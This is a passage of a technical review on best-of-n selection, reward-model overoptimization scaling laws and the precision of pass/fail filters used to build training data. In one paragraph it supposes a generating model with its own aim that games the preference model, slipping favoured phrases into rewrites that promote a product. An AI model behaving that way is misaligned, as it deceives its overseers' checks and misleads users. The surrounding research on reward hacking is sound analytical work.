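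Two of their theorems apply directly to a cut-off. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a thin enough tail by comparison, the survivors' average quality returns to that of the unfiltered pool as the cut-off rises. If the errors have a tail thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

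### Do the theorems apply to 16 rewrites?

Real filters often break the assumptions of these theorems. The theorems mostly describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict, and most of them require error to be independent of quality. Several also require scores without an upper limit, but many filters give bounded scores, such as marks out of five or the share of tests passed.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that bounded scores can't, strictly speaking, have heavy tails, and point out that bounding the scores prevents their catastrophic result in reinforcement learning. Bounding doesn't protect a filter in the same way, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order doesn't change the selection. The scores in the exploit example could all lie between 0 and 1, and best-of-n would still end up choosing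 only worthless rewrites.

If scores are bounded and quality is measured on the same scale, the preference model's error also can't be independent of quality. The model can't overrate a perfect rewrite, because no score exceeds the maximum, but it can greatly overrate a terrible one. The largest possible overestimates are therefore of bad outputs.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term "heavy tail" differently. It studies scores between 0 and 1 and applies the term to prompts where many outputs score close to the maximum. It recommends more cautious selection for such prompts. But the term there describes the scores, while the theorems above concern the errors, which a developer can't observe without some measure of true quality.

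If a filter's errors depend on quality, strict filtering can lose its benefit even when large errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The filter scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to outputs within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the cut-off rises, the average quality of the survivors falls back to zero, because mediocre outputs with large errors reach extreme scores much more often than excellent outputs do.

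Gui and colleagues found that selection can become worse than random if the errors vary most for bad outputs. In one of their simulated failures, the scores still ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which the average quality of the selected outputs falls without limit as selection gets harder, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. The errors differ only in their tails, which are thickest for the worst outputs.

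Thinner error tails can make stricter selection more harmful when errors depend on quality. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low quality, and stricter selection lowers quality faster when the error tail is thinner.

Dependence may also explain a conflict between theory and experiment. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two public reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores from one of the models, but the best they found scored only about 2 points above ordinary outputs and was extremely unlikely to occur. If light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, harder selection should keep helping, but Gao and colleagues had found that it eventually hurt. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent. They also say the OpenAI reward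 models that Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

The other problem is that the theory describes what happens as the number of draws approaches infinity, and 16 is far from that. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 draws, using errors whose tails ranged from very heavy to nearly normal. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked and then fell within that range. With the lightest of the heavy-tailed errors, quality was still rising at 512 draws, even though theory predicts that it must eventually return to the unfiltered average. A company that draws 16 rewrites might never come near that point, but results from 16 draws can't show that 1,000 would be safe.

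Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, read the theorems more pessimistically. They argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the gap between what developers want and what they measure is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They also argue that developers can't know in advance where the breaking point is. Their argument has some force for the systems they are concerned with, general-purpose AI that developers keep optimizing without a fixed limit. It is much weaker for a filter choosing among 16 candidates, where the company can measure the results.

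Measurements so far suggest that failures at this scale are uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. One reward model's selections were correct most often at n = 2 and about 6 percentage points less often by n = 32. For three others, any selection made the results worse. In these tests, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a measure of quality among the top scores, so a reward model's general accuracy offers some reassurance in practice, though not in theory.

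### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If two explanations of a refusal are equally good, the filter keeps the one whose wording the preference model scores higher. Longer rewrites might be somewhat better on average, but a preference model that rewards length will also pick some that are merely long. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing AI agents, compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since statistical reasoning can correct for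 it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. These views are compatible because the company can correct its forecast of quality even though it can't remove the error.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches outputs for which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better. It learns that length is always good, and strict selection then favours answers so long that the extra length adds nothing. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Reassurance could work the same way. One kind sentence may improve a reply to someone in distress, but six may leave no room for advice. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason quality fell in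 their experiments.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of extremal failure. The preference model may have learned a simplified rule that works well enough on ordinary outputs, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Or the relationship itself may be different at the extreme, for example if the longest rewrites in the pool were long because the model got stuck repeating itself. More comparisons between ordinary rewrites could help correct the simplified rule, but they would include few repetitive ones.

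Strictness alone can cause only regressional and extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model is a cut-off on the proxy, which they explain is enough to cause both. Causal Goodhart also requires someone to intervene in how the outputs are produced, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals.

Selecting longer rewrites is different from telling the model to write longer ones. Suppose informative rewrites tend to be longer because it takes more words to convey more information. If the company then tells the model to write more, the rewrites get longer without becoming more informative, and length stops being a useful sign of quality. Adding a comforting sentence to every rewrite would likewise raise the scores without improving the advice. These are causal failures, and a looser filter wouldn't undo them because the company has changed the whole pool of rewrites.

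Gao and colleagues use "causal Goodhart" more broadly, to include a filter merely selecting long answers because length and quality share a cause. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, that is still regressional or extremal Goodhart, because selection doesn't change how the answers are written. Training on the selected rewrites does change this, because the next version of the model will write longer answers directly.

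Adversarial Goodhart would arise if the model writing the rewrites had its own aim and could predict what the preference model would score highly. Such a model could add the favoured comforting phrase only to rewrites that also served its aim, such as those recommending a particular product. The filter would then select for the recommendation, even though the preference model didn't reward it. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but expected that more capable ones might, and that the trends they had measured might then no longer hold. A stricter filter would help the model achieve its aim, because rewrites without the phrase would be less likely to pass.

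## Measured curves for learned reward models

In theory, true quality can keep rising, level off, or fall as selection gets stricter, so the company needs measurements. The obvious experiment is to pick the best of more and more rewrites and have people rate the winners. This is expensive because detecting the small differences between neighbouring settings takes many ratings. Researchers have often replaced the people with a larger reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its score as true quality.

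### The first curves

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of this kind in 2022. Their models are long obsolete, but later studies still build on their formula. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the better one. They used nine tenths of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

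A language model wrote many answers to each prompt, a proxy picked the best of n, and the gold model scored that answer. Gold scores were scaled so that unselected answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Results for a single prompt were erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the answer a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

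Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the gain R from best-of-n:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. When d is small, the gain is close to αd. The βd² term grows faster and eventually exceeds αd.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) The KL divergence at the peak is α²/(4β²), and the gain falls back to zero at four times that KL.

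With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, or 4 nats. Best-of-n reaches 4 nats at n of about 147. The table compares this reward model with one whose β is twice as large.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
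| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

The peak is broad. With β = 0.25, any n between about 30 and 1,080 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain, and best-of-16 gives 90%. But the location of the peak is very sensitive to β. Doubling β moves the peak from n = 147 to about n = 6, and with the doubled β, selecting the best of 147 is no better than choosing at random. Best-of-16 works fairly well with either reward model, which is a good reason to prefer a moderate n if the company doesn't know its β.

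Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. It can't hold for every n, because it predicts that the gold score eventually falls without limit, and best-of-n can never do worse than the worst answer the model writes. They had less success with the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it well.

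They interpret the two constants using the kinds of Goodhart failure described earlier. The proxy score rises faster than αd, which they attribute to the winner's curse. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the amount of data fixed, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size.

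More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Training for longer on the same comparisons barely helped. Random guessing gives a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.693 on this task. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the error to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The company would therefore gain more from new comparisons than from reusing its old ones.

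Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally resistant to overoptimization, whatever mix of model size and data produced that error. Their results supported this only weakly. If it is true, the company could use held-out error to compare preference models with little compute before running any selection experiments, although a model with low average error can still misjudge the outputs it scores highest.

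The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers to begin with than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that a company could keep its strictness setting when it moves to a larger model with the same preference model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

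### How much selection the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, considered a reward model trained on M comparisons, with selection allowed to move the outputs by at most K nats. They found that the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so increasing the other achieves little.

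Their theorem describes a simplified world with a large collection of possible answers. The quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons can be exact or noisy, but whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the answers' quality in advance. In this world, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than:

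σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof gives two separate limits on the gain. The first is σ√(2K), which Mroueh proved for average scores; here it applies to true quality.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the best estimate of any other answer's quality is the average. A filter can therefore do no better than pick the best answer it has comparisons for, and only about 2pM of those answers are relevant to the prompt. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Setting m = 2pM gives a limit of about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

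Aouad and colleagues also showed that a filter can get close to these limits. They use M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers once, so 100,000 comparisons give a complete ranking of 447 answers. The filter then picks the highest-ranked answer from a random group of relevant ones. The group's maximum size depends on K. If the comparisons are noisy, the filter ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, and the errors average out as M grows.

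This construction ranks √(2M) answers, while the upper limit allows for 2M. Taking the square root only halves the logarithm, so for large M and K, the gain from the construction is still at least about 71% of the upper limit.

In the theorem's construction, too much selection is wasted but doesn't lower quality, as when quality and error were both normal. This is because the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons. With real reward models, too much selection can lower quality because the models make systematic mistakes.

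### The experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from real users, generated 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt. M ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to all 300,000.

They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. The experiment tests how the best achievable gain depends on M when n is tuned for each proxy.

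For the smallest proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √log M line fitted the larger proxies nearly as well, explaining 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The results were similar with a softer alternative to best-of-n that gives every answer some weight and higher-scoring answers more.

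The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation and a line in √log M explained 99.2%, too small a difference to tell the two apart. The fits are close because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M roughly doubles while √log M rises by 40%, and over that range each is almost a linear function of the other. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better.

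They also trained proxies on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the exact ones. For the smallest proxy, the formula still explained 95.1% of the variation, slightly less than the 95.4% explained by log M.

The good fit is somewhat surprising, because the experiment breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. Gold scores weren't normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad answers in all four prompts the researchers examined. The proxies also had no comparisons involving the answers they ranked in the test, so they had to generalize from other prompts. The theorem represents this generalization only crudely, through the single number p. The fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the theorem's explanation for it.

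The result means the company gets steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the gain by only 9%.

### How far n can grow with the data

More comparisons should also allow a stricter filter. For large n, best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats. The theorem's upper limit on useful selection is log(1 + 2pM) nats, which corresponds to an n proportional to M. In the construction that approaches this limit, selection stops helping at about log(p√(2M)) nats, or an n proportional to √M. In the simplified world, the largest useful n therefore grows at a rate between √M and M, so ten times as many comparisons would support an n between about 3 and 10 times as large.

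Applying this to a real preference model is an extrapolation. Suppose the company has 10,000 comparisons and finds that quality peaks at n = 16. If the KL at the peak grows as the theorem's limits do, 100,000 comparisons would move the peak to somewhere between n = 53 and n = 169. But the theorem limits how much selection can be useful. The peak for a real preference model depends on its systematic mistakes, which more data may or may not correct.

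Aouad and colleagues plot best-of-n curves for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they don't give figures for the n at which each curve peaks or fit a formula to it, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Their formula predicts the peak's height but not its location, which the company would have to measure again after adding data.

### Rare good answers and very large n

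Another way to estimate a suitable n starts from the reward model's average error and the chance of drawing a good answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes that chance using a quantity called coverage, which compares the real model with an imagined target model that writes only good answers. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the real model, averaged over the target's answers, so a high C means that good answers are rare. If 1% of the company's rewrites are excellent and the target chooses evenly among those, each one becomes 100 times as probable, so C = 100.

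Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues proved that, once n is large enough compared with C, the winner of best-of-n falls short of the target by at most a constant multiple of:

C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because there is less risk that none of the n answers is good, while the second grows because there is more risk of picking an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

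The square root arises because best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as probable, which limits how much it can favor the answers with the largest errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among selected answers is then at most ε√n.

Suppose a preference model is exactly right about 99% of rewrites but gives a perfect score to the other 1%, which are worthless. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. The pool has a 15% chance of containing at least one of these overrated rewrites at n = 16, and a 63% chance at n = 100. If an overrated rewrite is always selected when present, the average error of the selected rewrite at n = 100 is 0.63, not far below the limit of 1.

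Balancing the two terms gives a best n proportional to (C × log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). The best n is larger when good answers are rarer or the reward model is more accurate. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting the error to an eighth allows an n four times as large. If the squared error falls in proportion to the number of comparisons, as it does in many simple statistical models, ten times as much data allows an n only about twice as large. This estimate is more conservative than the range of 3 to 10 from the other theorem, partly because it holds even for the worst possible arrangement of errors. The company can't calculate an actual n from either theorem because the constants are unknown.

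Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall grows in proportion to √n, so a better proof couldn't remove the second term in general. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while with their more cautious selection method it shrinks in proportion to ε. When every good answer is about equally hard to find, as in the 1% example, this difference disappears and best-of-n is nearly optimal if the developer chooses n well.

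They tested best-of-n on mathematics and chemistry questions with known answers, so they did not need a gold model. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on school mathematics problems at n = 8,192, compared with a single random answer. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO-RM is the largest.

| Model writing the answers | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
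|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| LLAMA-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

Accuracy under OASST first improved with n, then fell below that of a random answer. The other three reward models still improved accuracy at n = 8,192, and some curves never declined. On harder mathematics problems answered by Mistral-7B, OASST lowered accuracy by 20%, while LLAMA-RM more than doubled it. There were exceptions. For example, OASST appeared to help LLAMA-3-3B on college-level questions, but that result has a large margin of error. Even where accuracy improved at n = 8,192, it may have peaked at a smaller n.

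Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems with n up to 256. When the reward models received the question and answer in the normal format, none of the curves had a statistically reliable decline. When one reward model received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The decline was no longer reliable when a placeholder replaced the question, so the changed format may have caused it rather than the missing question. A company could therefore make its filter unsafe at high n just by formatting the reward model's input wrongly.

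### Gold models are not people

Answer keys work for mathematics but not for tact or good advice, so the company's case is closer to the experiments with gold models. Those experiments measure how well a proxy reproduces the gold model's preferences. Any mistake the two models share counts as an improvement, so the true peak could come earlier than the measured one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may make their results misleading. They also note that people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, so even curves based on human ratings could miss some overoptimization.

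*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how uncertain a gold model can be when quality is a matter of taste. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from Reddit votes to choose the better of two stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. People wrote all of those stories, so the figure doesn't measure how well the gold model judges stories from a language model being trained to score well with a judge.

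They then trained smaller judges to imitate the gold model and used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on human stories than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. A smaller check with a different judge in place of the gold model was inconclusive.

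The best-of-n curves also measure only the quality of the selected answers. The company wants to know how good its model will be after training on them, and the curve for the trained model could have a different shape. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide some early evidence on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones.

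As the trained models moved further from the original, their win rate rose and then fell. When the researchers allowed a large KL, models often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well.

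This suggests the rise and fall isn't limited to selection. But these methods also make the rejected answers less probable, while supervised fine-tuning on the best of 16 rewrites uses only the selected ones, so the company's trained model could peak at a different point.

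## Pass-or-fail filters and the cost of false acceptances

Many filters return only pass or fail. Suppose the company replaces its preference model with a judge that decides whether each rewrite follows the principles. The judge can make a false acceptance, which lets a bad rewrite into the training set, or a false rejection, which throws a good one away. The model trains only on what the judge accepts, so the company should care most about precision, the share of accepted rewrites that are good.

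### Precision and Bayes' rule

Precision depends on three rates. Let p be the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good candidates that the filter accepts, and f the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Out of all the candidates, a share p × t are good and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × f are bad and accepted. Bayes' rule then gives:

Precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The denominator is the yield. The table compares a lenient filter, which accepts 90% of good rewrites and 10% of bad ones, with a strict filter, which accepts 50% of good rewrites and 1% of bad ones.

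| Share of candidates that are good | Filter | Yield | Precision | Candidates per good rewrite kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lenient | 26% | 69% | 5.6 |
| 20% | Strict | 11% | 93% | 10 |
| 2% | Lenient | 12% | 16% | 56 |
| 2% | Strict | 2% | 51% | 100 |

The lenient filter is right 90% of the time in both cases. But when only 2% of the candidates are good, 84% of the rewrites it accepts are bad, because there are 49 bad candidates for every good one.

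A filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f, which is 9 for the lenient filter and 50 for the strict one. If 2% of the candidates are good, the odds are 1 to 49 before filtering, 9 to 49 after the lenient filter, and 50 to 49 after the strict one. Making a filter stricter therefore raises precision only if it reduces false acceptances by a larger factor than it reduces correct acceptances.

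Real filters may offer a worse trade-off than this example. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge competition programs and tried penalizing it for accepting wrong ones. On hard problems, precision rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, while the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. Those figures imply that false acceptances fell by about a third, compared with 90% in the example.

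Low precision at low base rates is also a practical problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for fabricated citations. If 2% of citations are fabricated, a rate the paper describes as realistic, only about 16% of the citations that the best independent tool flags are actually fabricated.

### Hard prompts

A model writes fewer good answers to hard prompts, so the same filter should be less precise on them. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured this for programming problems. It ran programs through the tests that came with TACO, an existing collection of problems, and through more demanding tests of its own, then compared the results with official verdicts. The table gives the precision of each set of tests by problem difficulty.

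| Difficulty | TACO tests, small model's programs | New tests, small model's programs | TACO tests, GPT-4o's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 71% | 91% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 56% | 63% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the small model's programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong. The new tests were much more precise, and they also accepted more of the correct programs (92% on average, compared with 79%). A better filter can therefore reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving an existing filter's threshold reduces one but increases the other.

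A larger share of GPT-4o's programs were correct before filtering, which helps explain why the TACO tests were more precise on them. But a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Still, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that accepted programs were more likely to be correct when they came from a stronger model. Both results can hold because a stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. If the company upgrades the model that writes its rewrites, it should measure t and f again.

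### What more samples can and cannot do

A company short of accepted rewrites might simply generate more. Iyengar's formula shows the limit of this. Suppose the company draws N rewrites for a prompt and picks one at random from those the filter accepts. If s is the yield for that prompt, the chance of ending up with a good rewrite is:

(1 − (1 − s)^N) × precision

The first factor, the chance that the filter accepts anything, approaches 1 as N grows, so the result can never exceed the precision. On a prompt where 2% of the rewrites are good, 16 draws give a 13% chance of a good example with the lenient filter and 14% with the strict one. With 100 draws, the chance reaches its limit of 16% with the lenient filter and rises to 44% with the strict one.

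The two filters fail differently at 16 draws, so they are not really equivalent. The lenient filter accepts something for 86% of such prompts, and most of what it accepts is bad. The strict one leaves 73% of the prompts without an example. In a training set, a wrong example is worse than a missing one because the model learns the error, although for someone who needs an answer, a wrong one may be about as useless as none.

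Extra draws can lower the precision of the whole training set. Suppose half of the prompts are easy (20% of rewrites are good) and half are hard (2%), and the company keeps one accepted rewrite per prompt. With the lenient filter and one draw, 53% of the kept rewrites are good. With 16 draws, only 44% are, because nearly all the easy prompts have an example after a few draws, while later draws keep adding bad examples for the hard ones.

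Stroebl and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let models retry HumanEval tasks until a program passed. They counted a correct program as a gain and a falsely accepted one as a loss. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though they treated computing as free. The falsely accepted programs also followed naming rules less well, among other faults, so a model trained on them might learn these faults as well as the bugs.

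### Training on strict and lenient filters

These calculations describe the training set. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how precision affects the trained model.

In their first task, the model had to turn a one-paragraph brief into a complete video game for the Godot engine, including its scenes, scripts and settings. The strict filter launched each project and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors in reading the code or loading the files. The lenient filter only checked that the engine could open the project and quit, which it can often do even when the scripts are broken. Of 888 projects, the lenient filter accepted 887 and the strict one accepted 73.

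Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects. In each round, the model wrote eight projects per brief. The researchers kept up to two different projects per brief that passed the strict filter, added them to the training data, and trained a fresh copy of the base model. They tested it on 25 briefs from four types of game that never appeared in training. The share of projects that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6% after one round, 30.9% after two and 42.2% after three. Repeating the process with three random seeds gave an average of 43.7% after the third round. For a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 3.5% to 17.0%.

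They then reran the first round with the lenient filter. Both versions used 67 of the model's own projects, but 54 of the 67 that passed the lenient filter didn't launch cleanly. The resulting model scored 8.6%, no better than before the round. When they instead added 67 copies of reference projects, the rate fell to 5.6%, so having more examples doesn't explain the strict filter's success. Training on only eight projects that launched cleanly gave 11.3%, better than training on the 67 mostly broken ones.

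The second task was introductory programming problems from a collection called APPS. A model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on its first attempt. Zhou and colleagues trained it on three sets of 1,300 of its own programs:

- Programs that passed every test raised the score by 5.15 percentage points.
- Programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, raised it by 2.11 points.
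- Programs with valid syntax that failed at least one test changed it by −0.10 points.

The second and third sets exclude every fully correct program, which a real lenient filter wouldn't do. A more realistic filter, which accepted any program that passed at least half of the tests, scored only 0.98 points lower than the strict one.

To isolate the effect of precision, they then built training sets in which they controlled the share of correct programs. Each set again had 1,300 programs and covered the same problems.

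| Share of correct programs | Gain (points) | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.8 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. The evidence for this is strong on these problems, since the result averages over 23 training runs per set and also holds on 320 problems that the researchers added after they had settled on their analysis. Raising precision further helped at every level they tested.

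The gain also depends on factors other than precision. The fully correct set in this table gained 7.39 points, while the fully correct set in the first comparison gained 5.15. The two sets spread their examples differently across the problems, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

### What the matched counts hold fixed

Each of these comparisons uses training sets of equal size. Otherwise, a strict filter would produce a smaller set than a lenient one, and a difference in results could come from either the quality of the examples or their number. The more careful comparisons also keep the problems and the number of examples for each problem the same across sets, so a strict filter can't affect the results by shifting the data towards easy problems.

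The control also removes the main drawback of a strict filter, which is that it keeps fewer examples. From the same 1,000 candidates, the lenient filter in the Bayes example would keep 180 good rewrites and 80 bad ones, while the strict filter would keep 100 good and 8 bad. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the strict filter is better if the company generates enough candidates to make both training sets the same size. They don't show which is better if it can generate only 1,000. For the game projects, the strict filter needed about 12 candidates for each one it accepted, and the lenient filter needed one.

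In one follow-up, Zhou and colleagues compared training on 944 correct programs with training on a set of the same size in which 236 were wrong. The mixed set led to a score 2.17 points lower. When they removed the wrong programs and trained on the remaining 708, the score was 0.91 points below that of the full correct set, a difference small enough to be chance. Wrong programs therefore seem to do some harm beyond taking the place of correct ones. Removing them raised the score here, even though it left a quarter fewer examples.

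### False acceptances and false rejections

Zhou and colleagues also directly compared false acceptances with false rejections. They drew 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs, with the same number for each problem in every set. In one set, a quarter of the programs were false acceptances. In another, they simulated false rejections by hiding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filling the set from the rest.

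The false acceptances lowered the score by 1.58 points. The false rejections changed it by −0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. With 48 attempts per problem, enough correct programs usually remained, and one correct program seems to have been about as useful for training as another.

The company still has reason to care about false rejections, because real ones are less evenly distributed across tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checking programs that language models write for other models' tasks. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at a task, right or wrong. A filter like that removes whole tasks from the training set, and drawing more attempts doesn't bring them back. Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this kind of loss, because every problem in it keeps its share of examples by design.

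Generating more candidates clearly helped only with the strict filter. Zhou and colleagues raised the number of programs per problem from 8 to 32 and kept 900 for training either way. The score rose by 1.62 points with the filter that required every test to pass, and by 0.31 points, which could be chance, with the filter that accepted only programs passing at least half of the tests but not all. The strict filter with 8 programs per problem still beat the partial filter with 32, by 1.78 points. This comparison is extreme because the partial filter could never accept a correct program, but the result fits Iyengar's formula. Drawing more candidates lets a precise filter find good examples for problems that had none, without improving the precision of the filter itself.

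How much harm a false rejection does depends on how the model trains. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of programs for each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In fine-tuning, a false rejection only leaves out a correct program, but in GRPO it gives that program a low score, and training makes the model less likely to write it.

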